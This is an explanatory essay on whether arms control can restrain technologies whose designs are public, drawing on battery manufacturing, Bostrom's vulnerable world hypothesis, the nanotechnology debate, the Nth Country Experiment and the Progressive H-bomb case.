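# Can arms control contain dangerous technologies once their designs are public?

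## What a published design contains, and what can still be controlled

Arms control means agreements by which states restrict the development, production, possession or use of weapons. Some are treaties, while others are customs or unwritten mutual restraint. An arms-control regime is a treaty or set of agreements together with the bodies, inspections and export rules that support it. Such regimes are uncommon. States usually compete in military technology without any agreement to limit it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical survey by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

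Older arms control regimes developed around objects that inspectors could see and count. Much of what matters in a weapon now exists as information, and Nelson (2022) points out in *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control* that technical data can leave a country in an email. A design is an explicit description of how something works or is made. It may be a drawing, a recipe, a gene sequence, a program or the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Nobody can recall a design once enough people hold copies, and some people conclude that treaties then restrain only those willing to comply. How much a published design helps its reader depends on what else the reader would need.

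### What a builder needs

A builder must have four things: the design, tacit knowledge, materials and equipment, and an organisation able to finish the work. The lithium iron phosphate battery, a harmless product, shows that a builder can have the design without the rest. The recipe for its key ingredient has been in libraries for almost thirty years. In *Phospho-Olivines as Positive-Electrode Materials for Rechargeable Lithium Batteries*, Padhi et al. (1997) showed that lithium could move out of the compound and back in, and recommended it as a cheap, non-toxic cathode (positive electrode). Goodenough et al. described the same discovery in a US patent, *Cathode materials for secondary (rechargeable) lithium batteries*, which has since expired.

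Anyone can read the 1997 paper on lithium iron phosphate, but very few firms outside China make the cathode material or cells at scale. Over 98% of the world's supply of both comes from China, according to the International Energy Agency's *Beyond NMC batteries*.

Part of the gap is tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and from one another but that a written design does not pass on. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished five kinds in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Experts keep some of it out of print, to guard their tricks or because journals lack the space. Some goes unsaid because the expert does not realise that the newcomer needs telling, and the newcomer does not know what to ask. Some has to be shown or felt, such as what a good coating looks like. Some consists of expert habits that matter although neither person notices them. The last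 kind resembles speaking one's native language, which people do correctly without knowing how.

Collins's own case was a laboratory measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once set in motion. A team at Moscow State University had reported a quality factor, the standard measure of this, of up to 400 million. For about twenty years nobody elsewhere got above roughly 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figure. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian colleague then worked in Glasgow for a week, still without success. He returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week the group passed 100 million. One of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Lack of skill caused only part of the delay, because Western groups also could not rule out that the Russians had better crystals.

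Tacit knowledge also becomes a weaker barrier over time. Collins describes how it becomes routine: people meet and ask the right questions, scientists learn to state what they had been doing by habit, skilled people spread through the field, and eventually somebody builds a machine that carries out the procedure at the turn of a key. A technology that is hard to copy now because it requires skill may therefore be easier to copy a decade later.

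Materials and equipment are easier to see. The IEA attributes China's lead in these batteries to cheap raw materials from an integrated supply chain, to production machinery that is cheaper, more efficient and quicker to obtain, and to many patents. The original patents have expired, but the law firm Shoosmiths warns newcomers that many later ones cover additives, coatings and production methods. A chokepoint is a scarce material, machine, service or skill that a builder still needs after obtaining the design and whose supply others can control.

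Money does not always buy the fourth requirement. Northvolt, a Swedish company founded by two former Tesla executives, set out to make a different, nickel-based type of battery. According to the economist Ricardo Hausmann (2025), it had $15 billion in funding, $50 billion in orders and nearly 7,000 workers from more than 100 countries, including experienced specialists from South Korea and China. Yet its main plant ran at less than 1% of intended capacity, and the company went bankrupt in March 2025. In Hausmann's account, each supplier was a leader in its field, but the suppliers' people and machines had never worked together, and Northvolt expanded before it had learned to combine them.

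Others explain the failure differently than he does. *One year after Northvolt's bankruptcy, Swedish green tech says it isn't dead* (Crowcroft, 2026) reports that the company also blamed weak demand and geopolitical instability in a press release. Global Construction Review notes that the plant came to depend on Chinese cathode material and on Chinese machinery that often needed Chinese operators, so the failure was partly one of equipment and skill.

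The battery comparison does not fully apply to weapons. A battery maker fails if it cannot sell at a profit, and IEA's *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026) puts average yields in Chinese factories well above 90%, a level that new producers take years to reach. A government that wants a few dozen weapons can succeed even if it discards most of what it makes.

### Kinds of control and the stages at which they act

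A weapon passes through research, publication, production, possession and use, and governments can impose controls at each stage. Publishing the design removes some of these controls but not others.

| Control | Stage at which it acts | After the design is public |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy rules | Research and publication | Useless for the published part |
| Export controls on technical knowledge | Transfer abroad, before production | Usually lapse for the published part; continue for unpublished know-how |
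| Export controls on goods | Supply of materials and machines for production | Continue |
| Non-proliferation agreements | Mainly production | Continue for materials and equipment |
| Bans | Development, production, possession, sometimes use | Continue |
| Limits on numbers | Possession | Continue |
| Rules on use | Use | Continue |
| Inspections | Production and possession | Continue, but a copied file gives inspectors little to find |

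Secrecy rules work only if they are applied before a design is published. In the United States, the patent office must issue a secrecy order if the head of an interested agency judges that disclosing an invention would harm national security (Federal Register, 2025). The office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent while the order stands. The Federation of American Scientists' tally, *Invention Secrecy Activity*, shows 6,471 orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Officials imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 45 in 2020.

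An export control is a national rule that requires a licence to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to foreigners. Exporters in the European Union, for instance, must tell the authorities who will receive the item, in which country and for what purpose. Many governments draw their lists of controlled items from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among supplier states on conventional arms and related technology. Its *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) exempts technology "in the public domain" and basic scientific research, and Global Affairs Canada uses the same wording for the exemption.

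Under *§ 734.7 Published* of the US export regulations (eCFR), unclassified technology is not controlled once its owner has made it available without restriction, whether in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The exceptions are some encryption software and files from which a machine can directly produce a gun. So the exemption is a policy choice that legislators and officials can narrow, although a licensing rule does not delete copies that people already have.

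A state can still control unpublished know-how decades after a design is published. In July 2025, China added the technology for preparing battery cathode materials, including lithium iron phosphate, theSUBJECT of a 1997 paper, to its list of restricted exports. The item appears in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, and Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) confirms that it includes lithium iron phosphate. The restriction can cover what Chinese manufacturers have learned since 1997 and kept to themselves, but not what the paper disclosed.

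Governments also give up such controls in negotiations. China announced separate restrictions on lithium battery technology in October 2025 and paused them the next month after a summit with the United States. It has since extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

Treaties mostly apply later, to objects and conduct. A non-proliferation agreement is meant to keep a weapon from spreading to new owners by denying them the technology behind it. The main example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Supplier governments built export rules around the treaty, and after India's first nuclear test in 1974 they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate those rules. A ban forbids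 the weapon itself but leaves the underlying technology accessible, as the 1997 treaty on antipersonnel landmines does. Other agreements, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, allow a weapon but limit how many each side may hold. Rules on use can be narrower still. Many states have renounced expanding bullets in war since the Hague Declaration of 1899, but police forces use them.

### Dual use

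Most of the materials and machines that these controls cover also have peaceful buyers. EUR-Lex, the European Union's law portal, defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology that can serve both civil and military purposes. They include batteries, which the IEA says are used in electric cars, power grids and unmanned defence systems, among other things. China justified its licensing of cathode technology by citing the technology's growing use in sensitive areas.

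Governments more often license a technology than forbid it because of dual use. The object looks the same whatever its purpose, so a licensing officer has to judge the buyer and the intended use. For the same reason, European rules require authorisation even for an unlisted item if the exporter intends it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Controls can also be too broad. When Wassenaar members extended theirs in 2013 to software that breaks into networks, the wording also covered tools that security researchers use to find and repair flaws. According to Nelson, companies objected and the US government had to reopen the negotiation.

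### Limited bans, monitoring and coercive persuasion

People who think restraint is still possible after a design is published usually propose some mixture of three remedies. One is a limited ban, which prohibits some uses, types or quantities of a technology and leaves the rest legal. The standard example is the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. It still allows armies to use "dazzlers", which blind people briefly without lasting damage, and CNAS attributes part of the ban's success to how little it reduces military effectiveness. A limited ban needs a boundary that everyone can recognise. A rule against putting batteries in armed drones would be a limited ban, but it would be hard to enforce by monitoring battery factories.

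Monitoring means using inspection, reporting, screening or surveillance to reveal forbidden activity in time to act. Discovering a weapon after it is finished is much less useful. Monitoring may rest on ordinary intelligence work or on a treaty such as Open Skies, which let members fly over one another's territory at short notice and from which both the United States and Russia have withdrawn. A battery plant would be easy to find because it is large, uses a lot of power and has many suppliers, but a laboratory making a few grams of cathode powder would not be. States often resist monitoring even when they have nothing forbidden to hide, because the openness that reassures a rival can also reveal their weaknesses.

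Coercive persuasion is pressure meant to make a government give up a programme. It ranges from sanctions and threats to sabotage and air strikes, and often comes with an offer, such as sanctions relief. The harsher measures may change the government's mind, or they may only destroy equipment and delay the programme while the government's intention to pursue it stays the same or hardens. Either way, the design still exists, and the people who have already worked with it keep their skills.

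### Governments and individuals as targets

Discussions of coercion often focus on the "rogue state", a label for a government that its critics say ignores international rules. In the 1990s, American officials applied it to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, among others. The State Department replaced it with "states of concern" in 2000, and the next administration brought it back. No treaty defines the term. Its defenders say there is a real difference between governments that break their commitments and those that mostly keep them, and that the label marks it. Critics answer that the label reflects alliances more than conduct, because Washington seldom applied it to India, Israel or Pakistan, which all built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The label also suggests that a government won't bargain, but Libya agreed in 2003 to abandon its weapons programmes.

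A government has territory that inspectors can visit, trade that others can cut off and leaders who want to stay in power. It can sign a treaty and be punished for breaking it. It also has the money and time to train specialists, build its own machines and work around a chokepoint. An individual or small group usually lacks those resources, and so depends far more on what the design already contains and on what shops and laboratories will sell. But treaties do not bind private people directly, so states have to reach them through criminal law, licensing, checks on purchases and police work. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliged every state to pass laws against private acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Such laws must cover vastly more people than there are governments, and most of those people will never come to an inspector's notice.

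## The argument that publication defeats restraint

The argument against trying to control a weapon whose design is public starts from three premises:

1. Publication is permanent. Nobody can find every copy of a design or make its readers forget it.
2. The design removes most of the difficulty of building the weapon.
3. Among the many people and governments who could then build it, some will, whatever the law or a treaty requires.

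From there the argument can end in two ways. In one, a single builder is enough to cause a disaster, so a treaty fails even if almost everyone obeys it. In the other, no lone builder could do much harm, but governments expect one another to cheat and so drop their own restraint. The two versions need separate answers. Policing amateurs does nothing to reassure a rival government. Inspections can provide that reassurance, but they may never reach an amateur working in a garage.

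Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a well-known version of the argument about lone builders in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He pointed out that people have to mine and refine uranium but can copy ideas freely. He expected genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) to allow "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", meaning harm that individuals could do without large facilities or rare materials. He did not think this was true of older weapons, because nuclear bombs had required scarce materials and chemical and biological programmes had tended to be large.

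### The chance that somebody succeeds

A short calculation shows how much depends on that premise. Suppose that *n* actors have the design. Over some period, each has a chance *p* of trying to build the weapon, and each try has a chance *q* of succeeding. Any one actor then succeeds with chance *pq* and does not with chance 1 − *pq*. If the actors are independent, the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − *pq*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

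1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*

| Actors (*n*) | Chance that each tries (*p*) | Chance that a try succeeds (*q*) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | about 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | about 63% |

With 1,000 actors, one on average will try. Two people who agree about that could still give estimates of the danger that differ sixtyfold, if one thinks that a determined reader of the design will succeed and the other thinks that 99 out of 100 will fail. Much of the dispute over published designs is about *q*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. People who expect disaster tend to assume that someone with the design has nearly everything needed to build the weapon. Sceptics point to materials, organisation and tacit knowledge, such as the skill that the Glasgow physicists Collins studied lacked, although they could read the Russian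 results.

A low *q* does not guarantee that the risk stays low. The last row of the table shows that a hundred times more actors cancel out a hundredfold difference in difficulty. Difficulty also falls as skills become routine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), notes that when actors decide independently, the chance that at least one acts tends to one as their number grows. But this holds only if newcomers are roughly as willing and able as earlier actors. If a design spreads from specialists to people who are merely curious, *n* can rise a great deal without adding much risk.

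Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, "easy nukes", concerns a world in which *q* is close to 1. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted his colleagues to keep quiet, but to persuade them he would have had to tell them why. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the students forced out of the field would have wondered what the secret was, and some would have worked it out. An opponent of the ban might have published it, and foreign scientists would have found it anyway. Governments would then have used house raids and paid informants to try to confiscate glass and batteries, probably after several cities had been destroyed.

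Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and Bostrom thinks humanity was simply lucky that they do. His story supports the claim that if a weapon needs only a design and household goods, ordinary controls will fail, but it is not evidence that any particular published design meets that condition. Bostrom leaves open whether such a technology exists, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none does.

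The damage from one success also matters. Bostrom compares two weapons, either of which five semi-skilled people could make in a year. He expects most cities to survive if the weapon is a small, bulky nuclear device, but civilisation to last only a few years if it is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release. The formula measures the risk of catastrophe only for the pathogen, because a nuclear catastrophe on that scale would take hundreds of successes, which is far less likely than one.

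### What the assumption of independence leaves out

Real builders share obstacles, so their attempts are not independent. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the published design lacks something essential that no reader can supply, and a 1% chance that it is complete and always works. The average *q* is still 0.01, but with 100,000 actors the chance of at least one success is about 1%, compared with 63% for independent attempts. Adding more readers barely raises this chance, because if the design is incomplete, they all fail.

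Shared knowledge can also make things worse. The first person to succeed might publish the missing step, which would sharply raise *q* for everyone else. A spectacular attack would raise *p* by giving other people the idea. But the authorities also learn from failures. After one arrest, police know what to look for and suppliers become more careful about their customers. In *The Invisible Future* (2001), Seely Brown and Duguid criticised Joy for projecting the technology forward without considering how society would respond to it.

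The formula also gives everyone the same *p* and *q*. The people most willing to commit mass murder may often be bad at long technical projects, in which case multiplying the averages overstates the risk. There are exceptions. Bostrom mentions Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded Japanese sect that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. A few such groups could matter more than thousands of isolated readers.

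### When governments expect each other to cheat

Governments watch and respond to one another, so a formula for independent actors describes them poorly. A different calculation shows how suspicion alone can end a treaty. Let *B* be a government's total loss from building the weapon, including money, sanctions and the harm from an arms race. Let *L* be its loss if a rival secretly built the weapon and it had none. If it thinks there is a chance *c* that the rival will cheat undetected, its expected loss from staying in the treaty is *cL*. It has reason to stay only while *cL* is less than *B*. If *L* is a hundred times *B*, any suspicion above 1% is enough to break the treaty, even when the rival is honest.

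Publication raises *c* because every rival can start from the published design. Monitoring lowers *c*, and to do so it only has to reveal a large programme early enough for others to respond, which is much easier than finding every workshop. The complaint that treaties restrain only the willing is also less persuasive, because many governments are willing if others are, and a treaty with inspections is a way to meet that condition.

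The size of *L* depends on the weapon. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could expect to strike back after a nuclear attack, largely because submarines were so hard to find, so neither had much to gain from striking first. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whoever struck first would have survived more or less unharmed, or believed they would. In this scenario, which he calls "safe first strike", even ordinary leaders have a reason to attack out of fear.

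An arms race can happen without publication. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons while both tried to keep their work secret. Spies helped the Soviet programme, but Bostrom, relying on the historian David Holloway, says it would have succeeded without them within another year or two. Tighter secrecy could have delayed the race but would not have ended the rivalry.

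### Giving up dangerous research

Many of the proposed remedies first appeared in a debate about nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler foresaw "assemblers", machines that would build things atom by atom and could copy themselves. Nobody has made one. Drexler feared that some would escape or that somebody would turn them into weapons. The fear was already old, and Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) lists writers in every decade from the 1910s who worried about self-copying machines.

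Drexler considered ways of stopping nanotechnology research and rejected each. A scientist who declines to do the work leaves it to somebody else, and a country that bans it gives the lead to another, perhaps a more repressive one. He thought a verifiable worldwide ban more promising but saw two obstacles. First, negotiators can define a ban on nuclear weapons because the weapons need particular isotopes of rare metals, whereas biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical or economic benefits, and there is no natural place to stop. Second, inspectors can look for reactors and missiles but would have little hope of finding a microscopic machine. He saw the same two problems with artificial intelligence.

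Secrecy did not solve the problem either. Drexler suggested that the first developers destroy their records of how they made the earliest assemblers and give people safe versions that could make only approved products, so that few would have reason to start from scratch. He expected this only to delay other developers. Only "universal policing on a totalitarian scale" could stop them indefinitely, and he called that a cure about as dangerous as the disease.

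He also considered having the democracies and the Soviet bloc develop the technology together. Verifying a ban would require each side's experts to be constantly inside the other's laboratories, which would involve as much contact as a joint project. Engineers on a joint project would at least share a goal and a technical language. But cooperation would give both sides dangerous weapons, either side might still be able to disarm the other in a surprise attack, and everyone else would be left out.

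Joy read the same book and came to the opposite conclusion about bans. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which he attributed to the realisation that they take enormous effort to create but are then easy to duplicate. He wanted verification modelled on the control of biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", reaching into commercial laboratories and computer networks. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt an ethical code and report violations. He admitted that companies would object to exposing their secrets and that many people would resist losing privacy.

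The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound, since the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate to use as a model. It also applies better before publication than after. If a country stops its research before finding the easy method, there is nothing for others to copy. Once the method is published, giving up research prevents improvements, but readers still have the method.

Critics mostly attacked the breadth of the proposal. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), More called it unrealistic. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, agreed about the danger but replied that these technologies would inevitably be developed. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He was willing to give up specific technologies, such as machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment, but not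 whole fields.

Kurzweil proposes a limited ban with a plausible boundary. Drexler had already described assemblers that would work only if given a special synthetic "vitamin" or kept in conditions found only in a laboratory. A rule requiring such features could prevent many accidents, but a hostile builder could leave them out, and Kurzweil himself thought deliberate misuse a bigger danger than accident.

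Sean Howard, editor of the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, tried to turn these ideas into a treaty. His *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (2002) sketched two versions of an "Inner Space Treaty", named after the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The first would allow peaceful nanotechnology and regulate it. The second would prohibit all engineering of atoms and molecules and treat that realm as a kind of wilderness. He thought negotiators would have to choose, because the first is based on the view that the danger lies in what some people might do with the technology, and the second on the view that the technology itself is dangerous.

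Howard expected regulation to win, because so much money was already involved. The US government's nanotechnology programme had a budget of $604 million for 2002, $180 million of it for the Department of Defense. But he could not say how inspectors would tell defensive from offensive work, or how they would examine companies without exposing commercial secrets. Negotiators also do not know what to regulate until the technology takes shape, and by then it may be too widespread. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva, had kept an item on new weapons of mass destruction on its agenda since 1978 but, according to Howard, had never used it.

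The physicist Mark Gubrud wrote about nanotechnology and war for a conference of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded. He was concerned more with rival states than with lone builders. He thought verified arms control could in principle keep the peace, but that it would require unprecedented cooperation and would tend to collapse if states kept challenging one another.

### Watching everyone

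If a dangerous design is already public and needs only common materials, somebody has to stop the builder before the weapon is ready. Bostrom considers gentler measures and finds them too weak for this case. Threats of punishment do not work on people who accept being caught. He estimates that halving the number of malicious people would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive. He treats each factor of ten between those figures as about equally likely, and halving the number of malicious people covers only about a third of one factor of ten.

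He therefore turns to what he calls preventive policing, the ability to intercept almost anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and an officer looks at anything suspicious and can send police or a drone. He calculates that governments could watch the whole world this way for $140 per person per year, less than 1% of global output.

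Bostrom describes this as what some technologies would require, and does not judge whether it would be desirable overall. He warns that despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, that an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views, and that people who knew everything was on record might stop saying or doing anything unusual.

False alarms would be another problem. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if it were easy and could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. A system that caught them all and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of everyone else would flag about 800,000 innocent people, a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom expects the public to accept that ratio after a few great cities have been destroyed, but it is hard to imagine people accepting it while the threat is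 still hypothetical.

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a specific danger to appear before building a surveillance system, because building one takes years and a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours. He suggests building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. Julian Sanchez, whom he quotes, warned that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too tempting for anyone who later wanted to misuse it. In response, Bostrom proposes requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone can operate the system, and releasing only the information needed for a decision. He does not claim to know how well this would work.

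Narrower surveillance is possible where a builder still needs something scarce. Bostrom himself recommends starting with background checks on workers in certain laboratories and better tracking of key materials and equipment. These measures affect thousands of people instead of billions, but they work only if the design leaves out something important. So the case for watching everyone depends on the same disputed *q* as the fear that prompted it. Someone who thinks a published design still leaves a builder years of work and a list of specialised purchases has no reason to accept the Panopticon.

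### Who would control the enforcers

Policing in most countries would not protect the world from someone building a dangerous technology in a country that refused to watch its citizens. Bostrom argues that for a pathogen that could kill billions, even one such country would be too many, even if it were a well-run democracy that refused because its constitution protects privacy. He concludes that some dangers would also require global governance strong enough to compel every state. An international institution might provide it, or a superpower dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency.

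Drexler had rejected worldwide enforcement three decades earlier. Sanctions and limited strikes, which have a mixed record, would not have been enough for the kind of enforcement he was considering. Because the forbidden work would be so easy to hide, he thought the enforcing power would have to conquer and occupy its rivals, some of them with nuclear weapons. It would then be the most heavily armed state on earth and would have just shown that it was ready to use force. Drexler asked who could trust it to suppress its own research and to keep watching everyone else forever.

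Small yearly risks add up over time, which makes a lone builder look inevitable, but the same is true of the risk that enforcers abuse their power. If a world authority had a 1% chance each year of falling under the control of people who would abuse it, the chance of this happening within a century would be about 63%. Bostrom accepts that a captured world government could be very hard to escape, because no independent country would remain to show a better way. But he argues that some added risk of tyranny may be worth accepting to prevent mass destruction, and that setting up a careful system in calm times might prevent a harsher one from being adopted in a panic.

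In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom described and warned against relying too heavily on governance. History gives him some support. Governments have abused surveillance many times, and no invention has yet come near Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which is the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. But the technologies in that record were hard to use, so it is weak evidence about one that is easy to use.

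### Spreading defences

Defences limit the harm from a dangerous technology after someone has built it, so they don't depend on finding the builders first. Drexler put most of his hope in them. He proposed "active shields", tiny machines that would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. Teams would design attackers and defenders and test them against each other in sealed laboratories, built to burn their contents if anyone tried to open them. He argued that defence was feasible because cells and bodies have survived a billion years of attack by viruses and bacteria.

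Drexler himself, though, expected dangerous replicators to come before the defences against them, because they are much simpler to design, as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. To cover the period in between, he relied on a "leading force", preferably the cooperating democracies, that would reach the technology early and stay ahead. He expected it to use its strength, if necessary, to keep opponents from catching up, so that the shields would face only what attackers could assemble in secret. The defence would therefore begin with one side holding overwhelming power, although it was supposed to make coercion unnecessary.

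Joy objected that the shields would be extremely dangerous, because they might attack the natural world as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He thought that shields against engineered organisms and robots would have similar side effects, and that nobody could build them in time. His objection is strong against machines that copy themselves and act without supervision, but much weaker against a vaccine or an air filter, which cannot harm the people it protects in that way.

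Bostrom takes a position between them. He wants governments and scientists to slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, including air filtration and outbreak monitoring, so that the defence arrives before the weapon or soon after it. This could work even if every possible weapon is eventually built. He does not expect it to be enough where attack stays cheaper than defence however far technology advances, which he suspects may be true of nuclear weapons.

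## Nuclear bomb designs and the control of fissile material

Nuclear weapons provide about eighty years of evidence on whether publication defeats restraint. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most useful fact about the bomb to every physicist, which was that one could be built. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime project to build it, testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was that the bomb had gone off, as Burr recounts in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (2003). Anyone trying to build another still needed a design and a supply of fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes.

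### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", meaning whichever country got the bomb next. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began testing whether such a country could design a bomb without access to secrets. It assigned the design to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, physicists who had just finished their doctorates and knew no classified information about weapons. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The fullest account comes from the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that obtains and publishes government records.

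The rules called for a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, meaning that just a few would affect a small nation's foreign relations. The physicists could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified computing and technical help. They couldn't use classified information, but they still needed security clearances because American law would treat whatever they worked out about bombs as secret. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, since the facial expression of someone who knew the answer might have given it away.

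The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had an imaginary budget that covered only one kind of fissile material. They chose plutonium, which required the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because they found it a more appealing problem. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care less about an appealing problem and more about quick results.

Livermore had expected the work to take a year. The physicists finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years, and submitted the design to a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They believed the design was credible without a real explosion, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, had told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima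 bomb.

In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) doubts that this settles the matter and points out that government censors removed nearly all of the technical evaluation from the released report. In the sentences that remain, the reviewers disagree with some of the physicists' numbers and call confidence in the expected yield unwarranted. Wellerstein suspects that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most, well short of Hiroshima. Records released since he wrote include a State Department notice from the time that refers to "a workable nuclear weapons design", and they show that Frank told officials at the briefings that the experiment had succeeded. The records still do not show how large an explosion the laboratory expected, or how sure it was.

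The physicists also did not build their design, so they never had to make or shape plutonium, handle explosives or assemble a device safely. An appendix to their report estimated what a country would need to produce five to ten weapons a year. The largest expense was plutonium, which would cost far more than the three person-years of design work. A reactor and the associated processing plants would cost about $60 million at the prices of the time, and running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year.

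The physicists were not typical, either. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and said these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. They also had Livermore's computers. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a government with some able scientists could have worked out a plausible design from library sources in the 1960s. It is much weaker evidence about a terrorist group, which might settle for a smaller explosion but would have fewer specialists and nowhere to make plutonium.

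### The hydrogen bomb article

Twelve years later the American government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing a design in an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland had no access to classified documents and had worked out his account from public sources and by asking questions.

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless officials have released it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" rule because the information is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen thought of it. A patent secrecy order, by contrast, begins with an official's decision about a particular invention.

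The magazine's lawyers argued that any diligent reader could find the same information, and that other countries already had it or could get it. The government conceded that some of it was public, but replied that the article also contained key information that nobody had published, and that bringing scattered facts together could itself be dangerous. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb, supported the government in an affidavit.

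In March 1979, Judge Warren issued an injunction that was, to his knowledge, the first of its kind against a publication in American history. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), he accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and a group of resourceful scientists. But he thought it might let a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He pointed out that only five countries had the weapon, 26 years after the first American success. He also reasoned that a later court could correct the error if he wrongly silenced the magazine, whereas a mistake that led to nuclear war could not be undone.

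The Federation of American Scientists urged both sides to settle out of court. It predicted similar disputes over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA.

The magazine then found better evidence that the secret was already public. Someone had mistakenly declassified two reports on hydrogen bombs, and they had been on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, for several years. The government agreed that one of them contained all the essential ideas. Newspapers and magazines had also begun to print guesses. In June Warren refused to lift the injunction. He held that an accidental release did not put the reports in the public domain, and that the press articles were too vague and speculative to confirm anything. He admitted that he could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read the reports.

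The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that covered much of the same material. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie concludes that the lawsuit "backfired" because it drew attention to the article, in effect officially confirmed some of Morland's inferences, and turned collecting bomb information into a libertarian cause. By the late 1980s, an illustrated coffee-table book discussed the subject in detail.

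Nobody knows whether the article helped any country. Warren feared that it would speed up a hydrogen bomb programme, and testing that would require knowing how long the programme would have taken without it. India in 1998 and North Korea in 2017 announced that they had tested hydrogen bombs, although many outside experts doubt the Indian claim. No public evidence links either programme to Morland's article. A country also needs a working fission bomb before it can make a hydrogen bomb, so any government able to use the article must already have obtained fissile material. The lack of visible harm is thus weak evidence that publishing bomb designs is safe in general. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that a government reveals a guess to be a good one when it sues over it.

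### Whether weapons knowledge can be lost

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an important though qualified sense, contrary to the common view. Textbook physics would survive, but designers also depend on tacit knowledge. If they stopped designing weapons and retired without training successors, a later generation would have to go through something like the original invention again. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that a ban on nuclear tests might be enough to start this loss of knowledge, even without disarmament.

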